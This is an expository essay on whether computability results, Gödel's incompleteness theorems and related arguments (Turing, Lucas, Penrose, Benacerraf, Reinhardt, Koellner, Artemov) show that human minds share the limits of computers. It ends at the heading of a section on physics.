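# Whether human minds share the logical and physical limits of computers

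## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. The best known of its founding results, which date from the 1930s, is that no computer program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Computers also face physical limits. No signal can travel faster than light, and a computer must give off heat when it erases information. Writers on artificial intelligence often argue that these limits apply to minds too, because a mind is a physical system that processes information. On this view, no mind can do anything that no computer can do, and no AI can escape these limits by rewriting itself.

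In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye defends a strong version of the claim. He argues that the limits hold for every agent, evolved or engineered, and that more intelligence would not remove any of them. Self-modification does not help, on his account, because a system that revises itself cannot fully verify that its successor has kept what mattered. Yet Raye also expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge. Whether a limit exists is therefore a separate question from how far a given mind or machine is from it, though people often merge the two. The speed of light limits bicycles, for example, but it is too far above their speeds to matter in practice.

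The part about an AI rewriting itself responds to an idea from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces later talk of a "singularity" to this paper. The more sober current term is recursive self-improvement,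 in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system does the same again. Good's short argument doesn't establish where this process would stop, though logic or physics might limit it.

The everyday claim combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, about logic, is that some families of questions have no general method of solution, however much time and memory the solver has. It rests on theorems and on an argument that they apply to minds. The second, about time and memory, is that many problems are intractable, meaning they are solvable in principle but need time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the problem. Some of the key mathematics is still unproven, including whether P equals NP. The third is about energy and rests on physical theory and measurement, starting from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released when one bit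 is erased. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin links information, noise and energy at the thermodynamic level. If he is right, every brain made of neurons, whether a primate's or a praying mantis's, would face the same sort of limit.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

The claim about logic goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which describes a machine modelled on a person calculating on squared paper. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the contents of that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example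 prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, using four conditions. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

The tape is as long as the work requires, which makes the machine an idealisation. The rules are finite, though, so they can be written out as a string of symbols, and Turing showed how to turn that string into a whole number. For example, the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 gets a 47-digit number beginning 313325. A program is therefore a piece of data, and one machine can take another machine's description as its input. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the description of any machine from its tape and computes whatever that machine computes. A laptop running stored software works the same way, but with limited memory.

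Programs can be numbered, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no program that prints their digits. Programs also cannot solve the halting problem, which is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. People care about this limit much more than the first, because a solution would let programmers find every endless loop in advance.

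No program can do it. Indiana University's *Limits of Computing*, a set of course notes, gives the modern form of the proof, which goes like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. Give it any program and any input, and after a finite time it outputs "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Use the checker as a part in a new program, Q. When Q receives a program P as input, it first runs the checker to find out what P does when P receives its own text as input.
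3. If the checker outputs "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Q stops.
4. Now run Q on its own text. If the checker predicts that Q halts, Q loops. If the checker predicts that Q runs forever, Q halts. The prediction is wrong either way, so the checker was not perfect after all.

Programs are routinely given their own text as input. For example, compilers, which translate programs into machine code, often compile themselves. The proof also holds however well the checker is designed, because for each checker the same method produces a Q that it cannot judge correctly. A checker that can fail to answer avoids the contradiction only by never answering about Q.

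Turing worried that a short proof of this kind might leave readers with the feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he published a longer one. It concerned whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. He supposed that a machine had a perfect checker for this question and used it to go through the whole numbers, testing whether each one describes a machine that never stops printing. The machine copies the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number and has to copy the same digit of its own output that it is about to print, so it gets stuck. But a machine with a perfect checker should never get stuck, so no such checker can exist. Turing went on to show that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a 0. The name "halting problem" came later.

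The theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, but a real device has a fixed amount. Without outside input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will loop forever. So we can in principle decide whether it halts by watching it for as many steps as it has states. University of Salzburg's *What is Intelligence?* calculates that a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has 2^68,719,476,736 possible states, a number about 20.7 billion digits long. Testing a billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly 2^88 of them, so the obstacle for a phone is time rather than logic.

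### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorems

Like halting, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. This is Rice's theorem, and it means that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It must also concern behaviour, meaning the outputs a program gives for its inputs, because properties of the text, such as the number of lines, are easy to check.

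The proof reuses the halting result. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever outputs the word "yes". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then outputs "yes". The new program outputs "yes" exactly when P halts, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program halts, which the halting result shows is impossible. A similar construction works for any other behavioural property.

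Raye infers from Rice's theorem that there is no general way to determine what a program will do without running it, and concludes that a superintelligence could reason about another one, or about itself, only by simulation. This overstates the theorem, which rules out a method that works on every program but does not rule out analyzing particular programs. For example, reading the rules of Turing's four-condition machine is enough to see that it will never print a 2. Running a program does not always settle what it will do either, since someone who has watched one run for a century still does not know whether it will run forever.

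Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, from 1931, are about what formal systems can prove. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, and a program can list its theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. According to the first theorem, as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. According to the second, no such system can prove its own consistency.

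The first theorem, or something close to it, follows quickly from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. Scott Aaronson explains how he teaches this in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Suppose a formal system could express statements about programs and was both complete and sound (proving only truths). To learn whether a program halts, we could list all the system's proofs until we found one that the program halts or one that it runs forever. One of the two must appear because the system is complete, and its conclusion must be true because the system is sound. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

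This route assumes that the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Consistency is a much weaker condition. In Aaronson's example, someone who believes in a giant purple boogeyman on the moon is wrong, but his beliefs may never contradict each other. Kirst and Peters (2023) point out that this route yields a weaker result than Gödel's own and does not readily produce a concrete unprovable sentence, whereas Gödel's method builds one mechanically from the description of the system.

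Aaronson closes the gap by replacing the halting problem with a more lenient task. A solver is given a program and must answer "accept" if the program accepts and "reject" if it rejects. If the program runs forever, the solver may give either answer but must still give one. A contrary program like Q defeats every proposed solver of this task too. Any complete and consistent system would provide a solver, so no such system exists. This is the full-strength theorem, which the logician J. Barkley Rosser first proved in 1936. The difference between soundness and mere consistency matters for arguments about human minds, because J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel to argue that minds exceed machines, had to assume something about how reliable human reasoning is.

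Gödel's first theorem is always about provability in one particular system, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the common summary "some truths cannot be proved" as a misunderstanding. Any statement that one system fails to prove can trivially be proved in another, by adding it as an axiom. But even the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, leave some truths of arithmetic unproved, and proving those would take axioms that mathematicians do not today regard as unproblematic. The theorem does not apply to some other theories. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, as is Alfred Tarski's version of Euclidean geometry, and for each there is a program that decides every statement.

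### One method for all cases

"Undecidable" describes families of questions. Any single program on a single input either halts or runs forever, so either a trivial program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "runs forever" gives the right answer for that case, even if nobody knows which. The halting theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer in every case.

It is often easy to tell whether a program halts. If its only instruction is to repeat that instruction, it runs forever. It is harder to tell for a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This program fits on half a page. It tries 4, then 6, then 8, and stops if it finds an even number that is not such a sum, so it halts if and only if the conjecture is false. A perfect halting-checker would therefore settle the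 conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do since 1742.

Nobody knows whether the Goldbach program halts, but that does not make the question undecidable. Somebody may yet prove the conjecture, and the halting theorem would still hold. VoegelinView's *the halting problem* treats the program as an example of undecidability. It says the question is not "decidable" as far as anyone knows, and argues from there that insight and intuition have an irreducible role in mathematics. Logicians also call a statement "undecidable" when a particular formal system neither proves nor refutes it, and Goldbach's conjecture could turn out to be undecidable in that sense. It would then have to be true, because if it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and even a weak system of arithmetic could check that number and refute the conjecture.

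Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt, so a program can list every halting program by running more and more programs for more and more steps. No program can list all the programs that run forever. If one could, a checker could decide whether any given program halts by running both lists until that program appeared on one of them. A checker that is never wrong but may answer "don't know" is possible, though it must give that answer for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, someone could add the correct answers to the checker and make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not determine how many of the programs people care about are among those cases.

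Turing distinguished between having a general method and solving a single case. No machine can compute the sequence whose *n*th digit is 1 if the number *n* describes a machine that goes on printing forever, and 0 if it does not. Yet Turing wrote that, as far as he knew, people could calculate as many of its digits as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, they would need an essentially new method to get any more. Much of the later argument about minds concerns whether human beings can keep finding new methods without end.

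### Two theses with nearly the same name

The results proved so far are all about Turing machines. Applying them to people requires another premise, and readers often assume the wrong one.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that, if followed without error, give the result in a finite number of steps. A human being must also be able to follow them with only pencil and paper, and without insight, intuition or ingenuity. The thesis is about "computers" in the 1936 sense of people who did this kind of work for a living.

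Turing's case for it begins with how much such a clerk can take in at a glance. Nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting, and a reader who finds "Theorem 157767733443477" twice in a very long paper has to compare the two numbers figure by figure. So the clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols and see only a limited stretch of paper at once. Turing also assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, but he gave another version of the argument that replaces states of mind with written notes. In that version, the clerk does a single step, writes a note on how to continue, forgets about the work, and later returns to follow the note, which is a job a machine can do.

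Turing called arguments of this sort appeals to intuition and did not think they amounted to mathematical proof. Some later logicians believe that a proof is possible. Much of the confidence in the thesis comes instead from the discovery that several very different definitions of an effective method, including Church's, cover exactly the same functions.

The Church–Turing thesis does not settle what a mind can do. Copeland's last condition excludes insight, which is what the dispute is about. A mathematician looking for a proof uses insight, or at least does not follow instructions that she could give to a clerk. A Turing machine may be able to reproduce what her brain is doing, but that is a claim about brains, which the thesis does not cover.

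The premise that would support the claim is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical process can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version in 1985, according to which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Copeland dislikes the name because neither Church nor Turing endorsed or even formulated the thesis. He also collects passages in which well-known philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, credit Turing with proving something like it. Turing in fact proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can.

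The physical thesis does not follow from logic either. Copeland describes an imaginary accelerating machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. It could write 0 on an answer square and then simulate an ordinary program, changing the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. After two moments, the square would hold the correct answer to the halting question. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the accelerating machine is not a Turing machine. If anything rules out such a machine, it is physics. Apostolos Syropoulos, in *The Limits of Computation*, holds more generally that nobody knows where the limits of computability lie.

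The logical part of the everyday claim needs three premises: no Turing machine decides the halting problem, no physical process computes what a Turing machine cannot, and whatever a mind works out, it works out by physical processes. If all three hold, no mind decides the halting problem either, but mathematicians have proved only the first. Because that theorem covers only Turing machines, Gödel could accept it and still draw the opposite conclusion about minds. Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013) recounts that he ended his account of Turing's result in a 1939 lecture by remarking that it shows that "the human mind will never be able to be replaced by a machine".

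## Whether Gödel's theorem shows that minds exceed machines

The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned Gödel's remark into a full argument. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false, where mechanism is the view that minds can be explained as machines. If Lucas was right, then nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out. His argument goes like this:

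1. A machine works by a finite set of definite rules from a finite set of starting assumptions. Someone with enough paper could therefore write down a formal system, F, whose theorems are exactly the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. Minds can do simple arithmetic, so a machine that models a mind must do it too, and F must contain it.
3. If F is consistent, Gödel's first theorem supplies a sentence, G(F), that F cannot prove. In effect, G(F) states that F does not prove G(F).
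4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind. This reasoning works for any machine, so no machine is.

Lucas compared this to a game in which the mechanist moves first. The mechanist names a definite machine, and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine's assumptions, the new machine has its own Gödel sentence, and so does a machine that adds such sentences automatically. Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that also guesses, for example by adopting Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and dropping it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas answered that the machine must guess either at random, which would make it a poor imitation of intelligence, or by rules, in which case Gödel's method applies to the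 rules.

Lucas argued that minds are different from machines, not that they are better overall. He admitted that machines beat people at many things and that the question they cannot answer is trivial, but he thought one difference was enough to make his case.

### The disputed step

The weak point is step 4. Gödel proved that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, observes that F can prove this conditional too. But F cannot prove its own consistency, so the person outdoes the machine only by knowing that F is consistent.

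People do seem to know that some systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence. But a computer can do as well, because a program that lists the theorems of standard set theory will eventually print a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Lucas's argument requires people to have this knowledge about whichever system the mechanist names.

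People often can't tell whether a formal system is consistent. Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture to Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it, so the new system contradicts itself. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Finding out whether even this short list of axioms is consistent therefore requires settling Goldbach's conjecture. A system that captured everything a mathematician can do might be as complicated as a brain, and its consistency could be even harder to determine.

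Lucas saw the gap and conceded that "at best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are". The mechanist claims that the machine is equivalent to us, so our consistency would guarantee the machine's. But if we are machines, Gödel's second theorem seems to prevent us from establishing our own consistency. Lucas replied that the theorem rules out only a formal proof inside the system, and that a mind can argue informally from outside it. He added that a mind must assume its own consistency to think at all, and that it can resolve to withdraw any contradiction that turns up.

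This reply is partly circular. Lucas says that a mind which is not a machine can conclude that it is consistent, but his argument was supposed to settle whether the mind is a machine. Resolving to be consistent is also different from knowing that one is. Gottlob Frege did not intend to contradict himself when he built his formal theory of sets, but the theory turned out to be inconsistent.

### Machines that make mistakes

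Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that several theorems show almost exactly this. But the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the argument "the mathematical objection" and replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that nobody has proved the human intellect free of the same limits. He added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once.

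Lucas thought the last point irrelevant because a model of a mind has to be a single machine, and for any single machine someone named, he could find a sentence it could not prove. The point about mistakes is harder to answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people may be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's method cannot find a sentence that the system fails to prove.

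In reply, Lucas compared human contradictions to the occasional malfunctions of a machine. People give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also considered a machine with a rule for hiding its inconsistency, such as rejecting the longer proof when two proofs conflict. He thought this too arbitrary to count as reasoning, since the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another for no reason except convenience.

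That may be right about the arbitrary machine, but Lucas also claimed, too hastily, that a fallible machine which corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. A program can answer halting questions by guessing. Given any program, it immediately prints "runs forever", then runs the program and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because an observer cannot tell in general whether the current answer is final.

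The same program does well on Gödel sentences. G(F) is true if a search through F's proofs never finds a proof of G(F). So for every consistent F, the guessing program will print that this search runs forever, and will never retract that answer. Lucas could fairly object that the program is only guessing, without insight into any of these sentences. But then the dispute is about what counts as insight, and a person's confidence that a complicated system is consistent may be partly a guess too.

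### Penrose's versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that if mathematicians worked by an algorithm, it would have to be so complicated or obscure that nobody could ever check it. He thought this absurd, because every step of a proof should come down to something simple and obvious. But a proof can be simple even if the brain processes that produced it are complicated.

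In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose stated the conclusion more carefully: mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Replying to nine commentators on the book, Penrose (1996) noted that none of them had disputed this. Chalmers accepts it but does not think it threatens artificial intelligence. If our reasoning is some sound system F, then F cannot establish that F is sound, so we should expect that we can't either. To refute mechanism, Penrose has to rule out the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

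He tried to do this by treating F as a list of axioms and rules of inference. He argued that we could see that each axiom is true and each rule is valid, since we would hardly base our mathematics on rules we found dubious. It would follow that F is sound. Chalmers objected that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program. We could use them reliably without being able to tell that they are valid.

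Penrose granted that such an algorithm is logically possible, but found it far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions played no part in the survival of our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational. A mechanist can agree that selection favoured a general capacity but hold that it is computational, so this argument doesn't decide between the two views.

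Penrose also argued that people who built a robot mathematician could construct the formal system for its mathematics without inspecting the finished algorithm. They would know the procedures that produced the robot, even if these included neural networks and simulated evolution, and could construct the system from those procedures. But they could do this without knowing that the system is sound. For example, we know how to construct Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added, but we don't know whether it is even consistent.

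The logician Solomon Feferman checked the technical details of Penrose's argument and listed a series of errors in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). One was Penrose's claim that if F is consistent, it remains consistent when we add G(F) as an axiom. As a counterexample, let F be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". F is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the new axiom. But adding G(F) is equivalent to adding the statement that F is consistent. That statement implies that the Peano arithmetic inside F is also consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. So F is consistent even though it proves its own inconsistency, and adding its true Gödel sentence makes it inconsistent.

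Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings of the book. Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. Unusually for this debate, Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

### Supposing that I am F

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which Penrose regarded as the book's central one and complained that almost all the commentators had missed. It does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound:

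1. Suppose that F captures every method of mathematical proof that is open to me in principle. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. Since we are supposing that the axiom is true, F′ is sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by reasoning from "I am F". F′ consists of all my methods plus that supposition, so F′ should be able to work it out too.
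5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers, who presented the argument with the stronger supposition "I know that I am F", found it free of the obvious flaws in earlier versions. Penrose insisted that the supposition "I am F" is enough. If he is right, we could not be identical to any system we can write down, whether or not we believed we were.

Chalmers traced the problem to the claim that I know my own methods to be sound. With Daryl McCullough's help, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. The argument applies to any reasoner that can do arithmetic and believes what follows from its beliefs. Whenever the reasoner believes something, it must also believe that it believes it, and it must know these facts about itself. Gödel's method then lets us construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S".

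If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it believes S. It would also believe that it does not, because S amounts to the claim that the reasoner does not believe S, so it would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out, so it knows that if it is consistent, it does not believe S, which makes S true. If it is also certain of its own consistency, it concludes that S is true, so it believes S and becomes inconsistent. The proof does not require the reasoner to be computable, so a soul that reasoned this way would become inconsistent just as a computer would. Penrose's contradiction therefore gives us no reason to reject the supposition that I am F.

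Penrose replied that a reasoner can consistently trust itself if we restrict what it asserts. He imagined one that judges only statements of the form "this computation never halts" and always judges them correctly. It can believe, without asserting it, that all its judgments are correct. The troublesome sentence S is not about a computation halting, so the reasoner never has to judge it. He compared this restriction to the one mathematicians accept when they avoid talking about the set of all sets.

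The example shows that this restricted kind of self-trust is possible, but not that the argument about F survives the restriction. That argument uses the statements "I am F" and "F is sound", and neither is a statement that a particular computation never halts. Johannes Stern found in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory of truth and provability lets us formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He did find a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but thought the resulting argument implausible because it exploits a pathological feature. According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel believed that resolving paradoxes of this sort would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Nobody has yet resolved them in a way that gives such a proof.

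### Knowing that one is a machine and knowing which

Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Gödel's theorem in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), leaving open whether people are machines. He argued that if a person is a machine, they cannot know both which machine they are and that it is sound.

Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, illustrates the point with a dialogue, although he goes on to argue that human intelligence is not computable. An experimenter gives a man the description of a machine T and tells him that T computes everything he says. The man answers that he is sound, so if T does compute him, T is also sound and its Gödel sentence is true. The experimenter asks whether he is therefore willing to assert that sentence. He has to say no, because he knows only that the sentence is true if T computes him, and he cannot be sure that it does,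 so he has no basis for asserting it.

Lucas replied to Benacerraf that he had never meant to prove directly that minds are not machines. He offered a scheme for refuting each particular version of mechanism that somebody puts forward. But a mechanist claims only that some machine is equivalent to the mind, and this could be true even if nobody can name the machine. Similarly, one of two trivial programs correctly answers whether the Goldbach program halts, though nobody knows which.

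In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt made Benacerraf's conclusion exact. He added to arithmetic a symbol K, so that K(A) means that an idealised knower can know A. Whatever the knower knows is true, and it knows this about itself. It also knows the logical consequences of what it knows. Now suppose that the knower knows that it is machine number *e*, in the sense that it can know exactly the sentences that machine *e* prints. A contradiction follows:

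1. Machine *e* is an ordinary program, so by Gödel's method we can construct a sentence of arithmetic, S, that is equivalent to "machine *e* never prints S".
2. If the knower knew S, then S would be true, so machine *e* would never print it, and the knower would not know it after all. So the knower does not know S.
3. It follows that machine *e* never prints S. That is what S amounts to, so S is true.
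4. The knower can follow this reasoning, so it knows S, which contradicts step 2.

If the knower is machine *e* but doesn't know it, the first three steps still hold, and S is a truth it cannot know. But it cannot get from "I do not know S" to "machine *e* never prints S", so it cannot go through the reasoning itself, and there is no contradiction.

Reinhardt conjectured that the knower could even know that it is some machine, as long as it does not know which one. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that this is consistent. Similarly, a detective can know that one of the guests is the murderer without knowing which one. Carlson's proof means that arguments like Lucas's need more than the ordinary principles about knowledge that Reinhardt wrote down, though it does not show that people are machines.

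### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself claimed less than Lucas and Penrose. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture, as the logician Roman Kossak recounts, he argued that either no algorithm captures the human mathematical mind or there are absolutely undecidable problems, which the mind could never solve by any proof, however many new axioms it accepted.

Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematics that the mind can prove, and that the mind proves only truths. Then the machine's theorems form a sound formal system, which has a true Gödel sentence that the system does not prove. The system doesn't prove the negation either, because the negation is false. Since the mind can prove only what the machine can, it will never settle this sentence. So if the mind is a machine, there is a problem that it can never solve. Logicians know how to turn this problem into the ordinary-looking question of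 whether a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers.

The "mind" here is an idealisation. Peter Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), takes the first alternative to mean that the mathematical outputs of the idealised human mind differ from those of every idealised finite machine. A real person produces only a limited amount of mathematics in a lifetime. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this against Penrose, arguing that some program could print everything a person ever says. Penrose replied that a program made of stored answers would have to be vastly larger than the person it imitates, and that its programmer would need to understand mathematics to store the right answers.

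The reply is fair, but idealising also creates a problem for Penrose. He answers the point about human mistakes by saying that his argument concerns what mathematicians could perceive in principle, after correcting all their errors. That standard might be beyond computation even if every actual mathematician is computable and falls short of it. Penrose admitted that this may not seem unreasonable, but asked how computable mathematicians could even approximate such a standard. The guessing program is one example. Its final answers form a list that no program can compute, yet it approaches them by entirely mechanical steps.

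In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) examined Penrose's newer argument and found that it needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences containing those same notions. He gave a natural system for reasoning with them, called DTK, and showed that it proves Gödel's disjunction, the claim that the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are forever beyond the mind. But DTK neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction.

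### A program that a trusted AI cannot judge

A recent theorem resembles Lucas's argument. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

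Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always gives an answer and does not act at random. Someone then writes this program, which contains A as a part:

```
Gödel_program:
    run A on the text of Gödel_program
    if A answers "always stops":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

Like Q in the proof about halting, the program does the opposite of what A predicts. An accurate A therefore cannot answer "always stops", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude from this short proof that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

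The full proof covers systems that act at random or sometimes fail to answer. In this proof, the program takes as input a program P and a record of A's work on P, and checks that the record is genuine instead of running A itself. If the record ends with the verdict that P always stops, the program runs P on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. If A could ever give this verdict about the program itself, the program's output on the matching record would have to equal that same output with "Not" in front of it, which is impossible.

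Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version with a time limit, which matters because real computers have limited time and memory. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust A have a short proof of this, however large T is, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps.

The same limit applies to a human in A's place, whether or not her brain is a computer. Suppose Alice never gives a false answer, and Bob trusts her. Somebody builds a device that asks Alice whether it will stop, then loops forever if she answers "yes" and stops otherwise. Alice cannot answer "yes" without being wrong, so she has to say something else, and the device stops. Bob can predict this. Alice may be able to predict it too, but she cannot give the prediction as her answer to the device.

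Bob could also be a machine. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate could follow the same proof and print "always stops". The theorem therefore separates a system that has to give the answer from any outside reasoner that assumes the system is accurate. Lucas's argument relied on the same advantage, since he described the mind as "standing outside the system".

Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general. Their proof depends on A being accurate and on people assuming that it is. The human solver starts with that assumption without proof, and if it is false, the solver's conclusion may be false too. They also note the main objection to Lucas and Penrose, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Retraining the AI to handle this one program would not remove the limit, because the new AI would fail on a different program.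 But an AI that fails on such programs could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Whether arithmetic can verify its own consistency

All these arguments assume that a consistent system cannot establish its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, disputes this for Peano arithmetic. He accepts Gödel's second theorem as mathematics but objects to the sentence that the theorem shows to be unprovable, which states that for all x, x is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1.

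The axioms of Peano arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in structures with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In those structures, "for all x" covers the extra elements too. In some of them, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. Artemov concludes that Gödel's sentence is a stronger condition than consistency, which concerns only real, finite proofs.

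Artemov replaces the single sentence stating consistency with an endless series of sentences: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. Logicians already knew that Peano arithmetic proves each of these separately. Artemov describes one procedure that constructs all these proofs. Given the code of any proof, the procedure finds the complexity of its formulas. It then uses a definition of truth that works for formulas up to that complexity, since Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all formulas at once. The axioms used in the proof are true by this definition, the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is not true, so the proof does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove, in one finite proof, that this procedure always works.

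Such a result could be too easy to obtain. Artemov himself describes a procedure that checks whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the procedure confirms this by calculation. If it does, the system is inconsistent, so the procedure can derive anything, including the statement that the number does not code such a proof. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works, but that gives us no reason to believe that arithmetic is consistent. Artemov rules the procedure out by requiring a genuine informal argument behind the formal one. He says that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar informal judgement about which sentence really expresses consistency. That seems right, but then the formal proof cannot establish the system's consistency on its own, and Lucas could say that the informal judgement requires a mind.

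If logicians accepted Artemov's account of consistency, Lucas could no longer say that a consistent machine cannot conclude that it is consistent. Artemov believes that this undercuts the whole argument. But the Gödel sentence would still be unprovable, so Lucas could still point to it in his game. Peano arithmetic proves that every sentence in the series has a proof. To prove Gödel's single sentence from this, it would have to assume that whatever it proves is true, which is the same kind of trust in one's own reasoning that Lucas and Penrose claimed for human beings. The new method also does not extend far beyond the system that uses it. If we add Gödel's consistency sentence to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, Peano arithmetic cannot verify the consistency of the resulting system, even in Artemov's sense.

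## Whether physics lets a brain compute what a Turing machine cannot

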